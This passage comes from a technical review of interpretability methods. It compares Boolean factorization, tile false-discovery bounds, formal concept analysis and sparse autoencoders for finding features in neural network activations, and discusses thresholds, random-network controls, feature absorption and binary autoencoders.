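| 0.8 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 2,230 | 620 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 45.0% | 860 | 900 | 44% |
| 1.2 | 0.1% | 69.1% | 130 | 1,380 | 18% |

Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing a noise model. A threshold of 0.5 gives the equal flip probabilities that Liang and Lu assume, but it produces 49 false ones for every false zero, which is closer to what exact tiling allows. The two counts are about equal near 0.95. At 1.2, most errors are false zeros (destructive noise), as in the data that Nassau was designed for.

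The threshold also determines whether standard factorization can find a true tile. Any threshold above 1 turns more than half of a feature's active cells into 0s, so on average its tile is less than half full and deleting it lowers the error. A researcher who raises the threshold to remove false 1s may lose the tile instead.

Real noise won't be exactly Gaussian or equal across neurons, but interference between features can be large enough to matter. In *SynthSAEBench*, about 34 features with strengths around 4.5 are active at once in 768 dimensions. Two random directions in that space have a typical overlap of 1/√768, or 0.036. Measuring one feature along its own direction therefore picks up interference with a standard deviation of about 4.5 × 0.036 × √34, or 0.95, roughly a fifth of the feature's strength. A threshold at half the feature's strength would wrongly mark the feature as present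 in about 0.9% of the inputs that lack it. For a feature present in one input in a thousand, about nine out of ten firings would be false.

### How large a tile can noise produce?

*The Trustworthy Pal* (Hess, Piatkowski and Morik, 2018) bounds the false discovery rate of a factorization, which is the expected share of reported tiles that come from noise alone. A tile is a false discovery if it shares no cell with any true tile, so a true tile that the algorithm splits in two doesn't count as false.

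They assume that additive noise puts a 1 in each cell independently with probability *p*. A tile with *a* columns and *b* rows then contains *ab* independent cells. The probability that at least a share δ of them are ones is at most exp(−2ab(δ − p)²), by a standard inequality for averages of independent variables. Since a search can pick any columns and rows, they multiply this by the number of possible choices. In a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, the probability that noise contains any such tile is at most

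C(n, a) · C(m, b) · exp(−2ab(δ − p)²).

They use δ = ½ to compare their bounds, because a factorization with the smallest possible error never keeps a tile when the part of it that no other tile covers is less than half full.

In a table of 1,000 inputs and 800 neurons where noise turns on 10% of cells, the bound for a half-full 27 × 27 tile exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. For a 28 × 28 tile it is about 0.001. The change is abrupt because the exponent grows with the tile's area, while the logarithm of the number of choices grows roughly with its side length. If noise turns on 20% of cells, the tile must be 45 × 45 before the bound falls below 0.01. A lower threshold raises *p*, so a tile must be larger to be credible.

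Their second bound looks at pairs of columns instead of whole tiles. If two columns contain only noise, they should both be 1 in a share p² of the rows. The probability that any pair reaches a larger share μ is at most

[n(n − 1)/2] · exp(−1.5m(μ − p²)²/(2p² + μ)).

In the same table with 10% noise, two neurons should fire together by chance on about 10 of the 1,000 inputs. The probability that any pair does so on 36 or more is below 1%.

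Hess and colleagues added these bounds to the optimizer behind PRIMP, so that it deletes every tile whose bound exceeds 1%. The user must supply an estimate of *p*. In their tests, Hess and colleagues fixed this estimate at 10% and varied the true noise from 0 to 25%. Whenever the noise was above the estimate, the new algorithm reported no more than the 25 tiles they had planted, with either bound. On a table of film ratings, it reported between 23 and 35 tiles, depending on the bound and the estimate, while PRIMP reported 78. The smaller sets also had less error than PRIMP's.

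These experiments show that a rough guess at the noise level is good enough. They don't test the independence assumption, because the synthetic noise was independent by construction. Hess and colleagues leave open how to check that assumption in real data.

### Activation tables break the independence assumption

The bounds require the same *p* in every cell, but neurons differ greatly in how often they fire. Two unrelated neurons that each fire on 60% of inputs will fire together on 36% of them. Setting each neuron's threshold at the same percentile of its own activations makes all neurons fire equally often.

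Correlated interference is harder to remove. An active feature shifts the activation of every neuron that its direction involves, so errors in one row tend to occur together. Suppose interference alone turns on each of two neurons for 10% of inputs, and the interference on the two neurons has a correlation of 0.6. They would fire together on about 39 of 1,000 inputs on average. That is above the limit of 36, so the pair would usually pass the second test, even though neither neuron's own feature caused it to fire.

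Rows also depend on each other, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. 1,000 tokens may therefore contain far fewer than 1,000 independent observations, which would make both bounds too optimistic.

A researcher could instead shuffle each neuron's column separately and count the tiles that remain. This preserves every neuron's firing rate, but it destroys correlated interference along with the real patterns, so the count still understates how many tiles interference can produce. A network with random weights is a stricter comparison because it keeps the correlations that come from the text and the network's architecture.

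### Interpretable latents in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues made this comparison for SAEs by training TopK SAEs on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In others, they kept the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input, and randomized the other weights. As a further control, they gave the trained network fresh random numbers in place of each embedding, so a token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

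A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions with the fuzzing test. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomized networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. So a good average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

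The latents from random networks tracked real patterns in the text, so they weren't noise in the sense of the tile bounds. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the randomized networks, most latents responded to one token or a few at every depth, while in the trained networks the latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A random network can pass along the information that a word is "Tuesday" without having learned it, and a latent can then fire on that word. Whether such a latent is a false discovery depends on whether the claim is about the text or about what training put into the network.

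*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the experiment by keeping the trained network and making part of the SAE random. One version froze the decoder directions at random values, and another froze the encoder weights. A third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. In Gemma-2-2B, descriptions of latents from this third version scored 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. In the paper's headline results, the random baselines scored 0.69 at classifying texts with a single latent, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 at editing facts in the model, against 0.72.

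The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can still end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, far above what chance would give in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen versions did worse on several tests. With a frozen decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. So training the directions makes a difference, but it hardly changes the scores on some of the usual tests.

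### Testing SAEs and their benchmarks on known features

Researchers can count false firings directly in synthetic data, because they know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* matches each latent to the closest true feature and compares when the two fire. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the same activations, so most of the SAEs' errors don't come from interference that makes the features unreadable.

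Allowing more active latents helped the SAEs detect a larger share of each feature's occurrences, but a smaller share of their firings were correct, the same tradeoff as in the table of cuts above. Making the benchmark's feature strengths more variable improved the SAEs' directions but lowered their F1, because weak firings became hard to tell from interference.

These data suit SAEs in that every feature is a direction and features add together. But they are also difficult, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. The stated reason for this choice is that real language models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

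*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested SAE benchmarks on the same synthetic features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types and added a perfect one, whose latents were exactly the first 4,096 true features. One common benchmark trains a classifier on examples where two concepts always occur together, switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the benchmark's usual setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

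Accuracy at classifying inputs from a few latents was a much better measure of SAE quality, but it approached its maximum early. With 16 latents per classifier, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on single features, although the average cosine similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also reran each benchmark five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. On the one-latent classification test, the scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. By that standard, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is too small to detect with one run. The test's imprecision may explain the similar scores as much as the poor quality of the SAEs does.

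### What the reconstruction error contains

If the squared-error model were right, subtracting x̂ from x would leave only Gaussian noise. But the remainder also contains error from shrinkage, features too weak to turn a latent on, and features that no single direction captures. It can also contain most of a network's features, if those features are rare.

In one version of the harder synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the features' firing probabilities ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

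Differences in how often features fire account for much of this gap. A feature of strength *a* that fires with probability *p* adds about a²p(1 − p) to the variance, which is nearly proportional to *p* when the feature is rare. In that test, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all firings, so an SAE could explain more than half of the variance with no latents for the other 91%. A feature that fires on one input in 10,000 adds about a thousandth as much variance as an equally strong one that fires on one in 10, so leaving it out hardly changes the error.

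A small error can also mean that an SAE has fitted the interference. *SynthSAEBench* includes Matching Pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly choose the latent that best matches what is still unexplained. When the features had to share fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, unlike the other SAEs, which explained less, but their latents matched the true features less well.

On a real network, researchers can check whether the error matters by replacing the activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. If the error were only noise, the predictions should hardly get worse. Heap and colleagues report the increase in prediction loss as a fraction of the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. This measure is lenient because zeroing a whole layer usually does severe damage, so even a small fraction of that damage may be noticeable.

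### Error control for latents

Screening many latents produces false discoveries even when each test is sound. If a researcher tests 65,000 latents for a link to some property at the 5% significance level, and none is actually linked to it, about 3,250 will still pass.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with each other as the originals do, but they carry no information about the label beyond what the originals contain. If a latent has no link of its own with the label, it should look less important than its copy as often as it looks more important. The number of copies that look more important than their originals by a given margin therefore estimates how many originals exceed their copies by that margin through luck. From the 512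 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, the method selected 129 as related to whether a text was positive or negative, with the false discovery rate held to 10%.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the latents are distributed, and Enkhbayar approximates them as Gaussian. SAE latents are zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, so the approximation is poor where it matters whether a latent is active at all. A latent can go unselected because its signal is weak or because another latent carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no signal about sentiment doesn't follow.

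Other work on statistical guarantees is also recent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) concerns tests of causal claims that remain valid however often researchers check the results. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as a task for statisticians to take up. Knockoffs also address a narrower question than the one in Enkhbayar's title. They test whether a latent is related to a label, and a latent that fires on the word "terrible" could pass that test even in a network with random weights.

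## What have Boolean methods found inside real networks?

With synthetic data, researchers can compare the patterns a method reports with the ones they planted. They have no list of the true patterns in a trained network, so they have to check the reported ones another way, such as by removing a pattern's neurons and seeing what the network can no longer do.

### Rules between layers

In 2021, Fischer and colleagues ran this kind of check on the rules that their algorithm, ExplaiNN, finds between the layers of image networks. The rules link neurons binarized at zero and have the form X → Y, where Y is a set of neurons in one layer that are usually active when X is. X is either a set of neurons in the next layer or a set of class labels.

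Two layers of 100 neurons each already allow 2²⁰⁰ such rules. Fischer and colleagues choose among them by minimum description length, so they keep a rule only if it shortens the description of the table. Suppose there are 10,000 images, 100 of which show huskies, and a neuron fires on 500 images. Listing those 500 takes log₂ C(10,000, 500) bits, or about 2,858. If the neuron fires on 90 of the huskies, the rule "husky → neuron" saves about 350 bits, because the description can list the 90 huskies out of 100 (44 bits) and then the other 410 images out of the remaining 9,900 (2,463 bits). If the neuron fires on only five huskies, the number expected by chance, the same rule makes the description about 5 bits longer, even before counting the bits needed to state the rule.

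The rules also tolerate exceptions. A rule can apply when only some members of X are active, and hold when only some members of Y are. Requiring one member of X gives an OR, requiring all of them gives an AND, and ExplaiNN uses whichever number compresses best. It starts with rules for single neurons and merges those with similar X's as long as doing so shortens the description. On synthetic tables with 100 planted rules, it still recovered them well when there were nearly as many flipped cells as true ones. Every cell in these tables was equally likely to be flipped, but errors in thresholded activations may not be spread evenly.

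In VGG-S, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, one rule linked seven breeds of dog, including pugs and Pekinese, to five neurons in the last hidden layer. Fischer and colleagues generated an image that activates all five neurons together, and it showed the characteristic face of these breeds. Images generated for each neuron alone showed little that was recognizable. Other rules separated the neurons that huskies and malamutes share from those specific to one breed, and split Great Danes into three visually distinct groups. Fischer and colleagues also generated images from a copy of the network retrained on flowers. These were nearly the same as the images for the same neurons in the original, so they concluded that retraining had mostly rerouted existing features.

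These findings depend on how people interpret generated pictures, so the removal test matters more. For each class, Fischer and colleagues zeroed the output weights from every neuron that a rule had linked to that class, then compared the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights into the class. Zeroing the weights from the rules' neurons reduced accuracy much more for every class, in most cases to zero.

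Removing random weights is a lenient comparison, though. A neuron that often fires on a class's images is likely to have a positive weight to that class, so ranking neurons by their average activation would probably beat random removal too. The test shows that the neurons matter for the class, but not that they belong in the groups ExplaiNN put them in or that zero was the right threshold, since the network used real-valued activations throughout.

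### The last layers of 24 image networks

Hirth and Hanika binarized the last hidden layer of 24 ImageNet networks, along with the weights from that layer to the output. Each neuron gets two columns, one for "above the threshold" and one for "not above it". The results are formal contexts, the binary tables that formal concept analysis takes as input.

DenseNet201's collapse was typical of the ReLU networks. The table shows how well nearest-class matching agrees with the network's answers. Swish is an activation function that lets slightly negative outputs through.

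| Networks | Real-valued table | Binary table |
|---|---|---|
| 8 EfficientNets (Swish) | 94.4–98.5% | 75.8–95.7% |
| VGG16 and VGG19 (ReLU) | 94.2–94.5% | 55.2–56.7% |
| MobileNetV2 and Xception (ReLU) | 94.7–97.7% | 22.0–30.5% |
| 12 other ReLU networks | 57.5–99.9% | 0.0–3.6% |

Hirth and Hanika chose a threshold of zero in tests on small networks trained to recognize fruit, then used it on ImageNet. In the fruit networks, zero split the activations roughly in half even with ReLU, and the binary tables still matched the ReLU networks on 80–90% of images. With tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, the tables matched the networks on 94–98%.

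Hirth and Hanika attribute the ImageNet results to ReLU's lack of negative values, but the fruit results show that ReLU alone can't be the reason. A likelier cause is that many of the ImageNet networks average each neuron's grid of activations over the whole picture before the output layer. An average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if they are all zero, so nearly every neuron counts as firing on nearly every picture. The pictures then have almost identical rows, and the nearest class is almost always the same. The VGG networks, which don't average this way, kept more than half of their agreement. If this explanation is right, a separate median for each neuron would have worked much better on the networks that scored near zero.

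Every class had a unique binary row in all 24 networks. This is a weak test, because 1,000 classes were unlikely to share rows when each row covers at least 1,024 neurons. In the fruit networks, where the last layer was much smaller, a cherry and a plum shared a row in one network, and two kinds of apple shared a row in another. The binary table can't show whether the network or the binarization merged them.

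The lattices of formal concepts were too large to read. A last layer of 16 neurons gave about 130,000 concepts, or 5,000 to 7,000 if only firing counted, and 32 neurons gave more than three million. Hirth and Hanika therefore looked at parts of the lattice and searched for short rules about known properties of the fruit. One rule predicts that a fruit is orange when three particular neurons are silent, with a confidence of about 54%.

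### Arranging latents in a lattice

Zhang and colleagues apply formal concept analysis to the latents of trained SAEs, so the decomposition comes first and the binarization second. They treat each latent as the set of inputs on which its value is above zero. To find out whether the latents can express some human concept C, also a set of inputs, they use an operation called closure:

1. f(C) is the set of all latents that fire on every input in C.
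2. g(M) is the set of all inputs on which every latent in M fires.
3. The closure of C is g(f(C)).

For example, suppose the latents in the dog-and-car table are neurons, and C contains only the photograph of the dog alone. Neurons A and B fire on that photograph, but both also fire on the photograph with a dog and a car, so the closure contains both. Requiring certain neurons to fire therefore can't select the first photograph without the second.

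The closure is the smallest set containing C that an AND of latents can pick out. Any such AND can use only latents that fire on all of C, all of which belong to f(C), and adding the remaining members of f(C) never enlarges the set. If two concepts have the same closure, no AND of latents can separate them, and Zhang and colleagues call them merged. If one concept's closure contains all of another concept, the first is the parent of the second.

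The first test used points in a plane, grouped into 12 overlapping clusters. When L0, the average number of latents active per input, was near 2, 59% of the clusters were merged in ReLU SAEs and 76% in TopK SAEs. With an L0 near 64, about three-quarters of the clusters had closures that contained no other whole cluster. When more latents fire on each input, an AND can combine more conditions, so the descriptions become narrower even if each latent stays broad.

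The lattices also contained parent-child relations, although the labels had no hierarchy. The closure of an inner cluster covered 92–95% of its outer neighbour on average, while the closure of an outer cluster covered only 70–73% of its inner neighbour. This may be because a ReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a straight line. If the line passes just inside an inner cluster, the latent usually also fires on whatever lies further out, but a latent for the outer cluster can exclude the inner one if its line runs between them.

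This false hierarchy involves no noise, so the statistical bounds on tiles do not rule it out. It also leads to wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues chose the best combination of latents for each cluster, then checked which cluster that combination fitted best. For clusters that were parents in the lattice, the best fit was a different cluster in at least 80% of cases, compared with less than 5% for children.

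### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

To study a language model, Zhang and colleagues needed concepts with exact labels, so they used spelling. They took the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters and grouped them by first letter. They then examined 36 public SAEs, half ReLU and half TopK, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and six sparsity levels. A linear classifier could identify the first letter from the model's activations with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations did contain this information.

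Exact closure was useless on these data because hardly any latent fires on every token that starts with a given letter. A latent was therefore counted as covering a letter if it fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Even then, combining all the covering latents with AND produced a set that no longer covered the letter for 99% of letters in the ReLU SAEs and 84% in the TopK SAEs. If two latents each miss a different fifth of a letter's tokens, for example, they fire together on only 60% of them.

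For each letter, they settled on a single latent, the smallest one that fires on at least 70% of the letter's tokens, and called the set of tokens on which it fires the letter's node. This departs from closure. In addition to the threshold at zero, it uses the 70% threshold for covering a letter and another 70% threshold for counting one set as inside another. They set these numbers by hand and only partly checked other values.

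A node matches a letter if it holds the letter and at least 70% of its tokens start with it. Across 936 combinations of SAE and letter, the node matched only 5% of the time. In 55% of cases, it held almost the whole letter, and no other letter, but was 2.7 times as large as the letter. The node for *b*, for example, also included getBean and listBox. The extra tokens were especially likely to have the letter in second place, so the latents seem to represent something like "this letter near the start". Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead of the smallest also gave 5%, so the mismatch doesn't come from the rule for choosing nodes.

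Ordinary label scores can hide such a mismatch. A language model's rule for the *b* latent scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of matching the groups' true proportions, which favours broad rules.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the nodes keep the order of human concepts. Every token that starts with *st* also starts with *s*, so the node for *st* should lie inside the node for *s*. They tested 1,614 such pairs in each SAE, or 58,104 in all.

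| Pairs | Still nested | Same node | Neither inside the other | Larger concept has no usable node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Two-letter prefix in a letter | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random part of a letter, same size | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Word list in a group (weekdays in "time") | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random part of a group, same size | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

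The 0.8% figure understates how well the SAEs do. When the two concepts share a node, it is the larger concept's node, and the smaller concept has none of its own. The latent with the best F1 for a prefix typically covers only about 15% of the prefix, so the 70% rule excludes that latent. A lower threshold would change how some of these pairs are classified.

The real departures from the human order are the pairs in which neither node lies inside the other, and the comparison with random subsets shows that they don't arise by chance. Tokens starting with *tw* mostly lie in the node for *t*, but they also lie in the node for *w*. In one SAE, the node for *w* is smaller, so *tw* ends up under *w*. Which parent a prefix gets depends on choosing the smallest latent, but a tree of first letters would have no place for the second parent.

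Zhang and colleagues got a more orderly picture by starting from the latents. For each latent, they found the smallest other latent that contained at least 70% of its tokens. When this container fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of a sample of 40 pairs were "kind of" relations, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. When it fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs were. Of the latents that had a container, 87% had one this large. A lattice of latents therefore contains a usable hierarchy, but most of its inclusions are not "kind of" relations.

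### Feature absorption

Feature absorption occurs when the latent for a general feature fails to fire on some inputs that have the feature, and a more specific latent fires instead. For instance, a latent for "starts with *s*" might not fire on "stasis" while a latent for *st* does. The usual explanation is that the sparsity objective penalizes each active latent. Since every *st* token starts with *s*, using the *st* latent to represent both features incurs a smaller penalty than activating two latents, so the specific latent absorbs part of the general feature.

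Zhang and colleagues found that absorbing latents, which fire in place of another latent, represent concepts that overlap with that latent's concept but are not subsets of it. In a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the main *s* latent did not fire on 682 test tokens that start with *s*. On 306 of them, a single latent for the letters *st* fired instead. But only 56% of the tokens on which the *st* latent fires start with *s*, and the others include "estanding" and "RestController". The main latent represents "an *s* near the start" and the other represents "*st* anywhere". Where both apply, the SAE uses the more specific one.

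In the other SAEs too, none of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired only where the corresponding letter latent fired, and about half of the tokens they fired on didn't start with the letter. The first result is partly due to selection, because Zhang and colleagues chose latents that fire where the letter latent doesn't. The second is better evidence that these latents are more than narrow versions of a letter latent.

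The relationship between the two latents also depends on L0. The table covers TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. A narrower latent is any other latent with at least half of its tokens in the letter.

| L0 | Letter latent fires when a narrower one does | Letter's tokens on which only a narrower latent fires | Letters for which the main latent fires on at least half the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
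| 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 0% | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, a researcher would report absorption; at 160, a hierarchy; and at 640, a polysemantic latent that responds to about nine letters. The L0 of 160 is close to the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found to work best for the same model, using different SAEs and tests.

In TopK SAEs, much of the absorption comes from the rule that only the *k* highest-scoring latents can fire. With *k* = 20, the letter latent scored above zero on 85–96% of the tokens where only a narrower latent fired, but at least 20 other latents scored higher. A threshold of zero would have recorded the letter as present on most of those tokens. Raising *k* slightly would seldom be enough, because in SAEs with *k* of 80 or more, the inactive letter latent typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th.

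### Reading logic from the signs of weights

Binarized activations depend on which inputs a researcher uses. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) instead sort a network's weights into positive, negative and zero.

Adler and colleagues build on the fact that a single ReLU neuron can compute an AND. If x₃ and x₆ are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. A network can repeat this calculation on several neurons, and they call this set of neurons the code for that AND. Codes may share neurons, so a neuron can be polysemantic, but two codes should not share many.

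To see whether training produces such codes, they trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on an OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. Among the hidden neurons with positive weights to the output, the two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, which formed a pair, shared six neurons with positive weights, while inputs 3 and 4, which belonged to different ANDs, shared only two. One neuron served four of the eight ANDs, so the network was polysemantic even though it had enough neurons to give each AND its own.

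Adler and colleagues also recovered the formula from the first layer of weights by matching each input with the one whose weights were most strongly correlated with its own. This worked almost perfectly whenever the network had learned the formula well. But the calculation uses the weights' absolute values, which discards their signs and keeps their magnitudes. Hidden neurons with negative weights to the output tend to give paired inputs opposite signs, and taking absolute values removes this difference. The recovery is good evidence that paired inputs share neurons, but it doesn't show that signs alone are enough to recover the formula.

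In a larger experiment, Adler and colleagues did count signs. The networks had 32 inputs and 16 to 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had 2 to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. For every clause, they counted the hidden neurons that had positive weights from all four inputs and a positive weight to the output. With 64 hidden neurons and four clauses, the average was 14 neurons per clause. Chance predicts about two, because about half of the neurons have positive output weights and random signs would make all four input weights positive in one case out of 16. Errors appeared once there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons, when the average had fallen below two.

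They explain this limit by counting the available weights. With *j* hidden neurons and *l* inputs, about *j*/2 neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their incoming weights are positive, which gives *jl*/4 positive weights. Each pattern uses four, so *k* clauses can have about

jl/(16k)

patterns each. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses the formula gives two, which is what they observed. It assumes that clauses don't share weights, however, so it can't hold for much longer formulas. Random signs produce *j*/32 patterns per clause however many clauses there are, and this exceeds the supposed limit once *k* is greater than 2*l*. With 32 inputs that happens above 64 clauses, exactly where the experiments stopped.

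Most of the evidence comes from one-hidden-layer networks that learned formulas the experimenters had chosen. Signs may be less informative about a language model, where nobody knows the formula and a layer's inputs are rarely 0 or 1.

*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) keeps more of the magnitude by writing each weight as a binary number with several digits. Each digit gives a table of zeros and ones, and formal concept analysis is then used to find blocks across all the tables. With *b* digits, the error in a weight is at most 1/2^(b+1) of the weights' range, so four digits limit it to about 3%. The method only works for very small problems because it needs an input for every combination of the original properties, which means more than a million inputs for 20 properties.

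### What an SAE alone would report

An SAE alone provides a list of latents, each with a direction and the inputs that activate it. Only Zhang and colleagues applied a Boolean method to the same latents, so theirs is the only direct comparison here.

Combining latents sometimes picked out a concept better than any single latent did. In a ReLU SAE trained on photographs, the best single latent for tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 of 0.45, and requiring five latents to fire together raised it to 0.77. In Gemma, Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that often fire together and had a language model write a rule describing the tokens on which both fired. The rule fitted well for 31% of the pairs. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for arranging and sorting, and together they picked out verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete".

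For other purposes, the more complex methods added little. Across all the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues trained on photographs and reviews, the best detector for 12 of 15 concepts was a single TopK latent. In the TopK SAEs for Gemma, absorption could also be measured without a lattice, by counting the tokens on which a narrower latent fires but the letter latent doesn't. This count had a correlation of 0.975 with the standard measure. The lattice was more useful for nested concepts. If each prefix and each letter is matched only to its best latent, the two latents usually look unrelated, and a researcher can't tell whether the prefix shares its letter's node or has moved under another letter.

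Nobody has compared the other studies' findings with those of an SAE. Fischer and colleagues compared their rules with images for single neurons and with average activations. An SAE trained on the same layer of VGG-S might have found the dog-face group as one latent whose direction mixes the five neurons, or split the group by breed. Hirth and Hanika compared their tables with the networks themselves and consider it an advantage that their method needs no autoencoder. Adler and colleagues argue that SAEs and transcoders (similar networks that predict a layer's output from its input) only approximate the original computation, but they did not train either on their formula networks.

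None of these studies applied Boolean factorization or tiling to a network's activations. They searched for rules, built lattices or read weights, so the evidence on trained networks doesn't cover the algorithms with the best-developed theory of noise and false discovery. The formula networks would be a good place to compare those algorithms with SAEs, because the experimenters know every clause and both kinds of method could work from the same activations.

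## What happens when an autoencoder's features may only be on or off?

Most of these studies binarized units that had been trained with real-valued activations. An autoencoder can instead be trained with latents that output only 0 or 1, although this requires a special technique.

### Training through a step

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For an encoder weight *w*, the gradient is a product of three factors,

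∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂f · ∂f/∂z · ∂z/∂w,

where *z* is the latent's score and *f* is its output. If *f* is 1 for positive scores and 0 otherwise, a tiny change in *z* almost never changes *f*. The middle factor is then zero, so the whole product is zero and the encoder never learns.

The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which keeps the step when computing the output but replaces the middle factor when computing the gradient. Bengio, Léonard and Courville replaced it with 1 in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). They also described a version that uses the slope of the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a latent has a score of 0.4 and the loss falls by 2 for each unit its output falls. The true gradient with respect to the score is 0, the first version gives 2, and the sigmoid version gives 2 × 0.24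 = 0.48. At a score of 5, the sigmoid version gives only 0.013, so it mostly moves latents whose scores are close to the threshold.

These gradients are biased, meaning they are wrong on average as well as on single inputs. *MuProp* (2015) reports that an unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks. However, *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives a justification for the sigmoid version. If random noise is added to the score before the step, the probability that the latent is on rises smoothly with the score, and the slope of that probability can replace the missing factor. The sigmoid's slope therefore approximates the true gradient of a noisy version of the network.

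The choice of gradient estimator can matter a great deal. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy levelled off below about 93% when the hidden layer used the first estimator, but exceeded 98% with a different one. A binary autoencoder can therefore do badly because of its gradient estimate, even if binary latents would have been good enough.

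### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features* (2023), the forerunner of binary SAEs, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman put the on-or-off restriction into the language model itself. They replaced the activations at a given point in the network with the sum of *k* vectors, called codes, from a learned list. They chose the *k* codes closest in direction to the original activations and added each at a fixed strength. They then fine-tuned the whole network, using a straight-through estimator, so that later layers could adapt to the codes.

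In a model with 410 million parameters, using eight codes per attention head raised the prediction loss on Wikipedia text from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (2.72). The codes were much easier to interpret than neurons, though. On an artificial task with 100 hidden states, in a network with 128 neurons per layer, codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Swapping in the codes for another state moved the network's predictions almost entirely to that state. But the network in this test produced valid transitions between states only 64% of the time, compared with 97% without codebooks.

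The codes also describe the fine-tuned network, not the original. When Tamkin and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained the codes only to reconstruct its activations, performance was significantly worse. Training a binary SAE poses this harder problem, because binary SAEs are meant to explain a model without changing it.

### Binary latents in SmolLM2

Quirke and colleagues trained binary SAEs and transcoders on SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Most of their results come from skip-transcoders, which predict the output of a layer's block of neurons from the block's input *x*:

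ŷ = W_dec B(TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)) + W_skip x + b_dec.

B sets every positive value to 1. The term W_skip x is a continuous linear path from input to output, so some magnitudes can still reach the output without passing through a latent.

The binary versions had a larger reconstruction error than the continuous ones, and they raised the model's prediction loss more when they replaced the original block. To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents from each of four layers and scored the descriptions with detection and fuzzing tests. They drew the examples evenly from weak and strong activations, so continuous latents couldn't score well on their strongest activations alone. In the SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters, binary latents matched or beat continuous ones on average fuzzing score at every layer and every *k*.

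Weighting each latent's score by how often it fired reversed the result. Suppose 99 latents score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while one latent scores 0.5 and fires on half of them. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57. Something similar happened in layer 9 of the model. Some binary latents there fired on more than half of 10 million tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%, and the very frequent binary latents tended to have low scores. Someone who wants to explain what the model does with a particular text needs the weighted average, because it describes a firing picked at random rather than a latent picked at random.

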